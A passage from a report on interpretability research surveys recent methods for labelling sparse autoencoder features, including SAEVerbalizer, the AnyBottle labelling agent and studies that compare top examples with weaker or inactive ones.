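Research published since then still relies on examples. *SAEVerbalizer*, from August 2026, generates labels from a feature's internal representation but filters features by checking reference labels against marked examples. *AnyBottle*, from October, describes a labelling agent that runs up to 25 rounds of experiments on a feature. The agent starts with the feature's four strongest images, though one version receives only a written summary of them because the images would take up too much space. In November, Gu and colleagues and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* both used top examples along with weaker or inactive ones. The methods that large AI companies use internally may differ from those in published papers.
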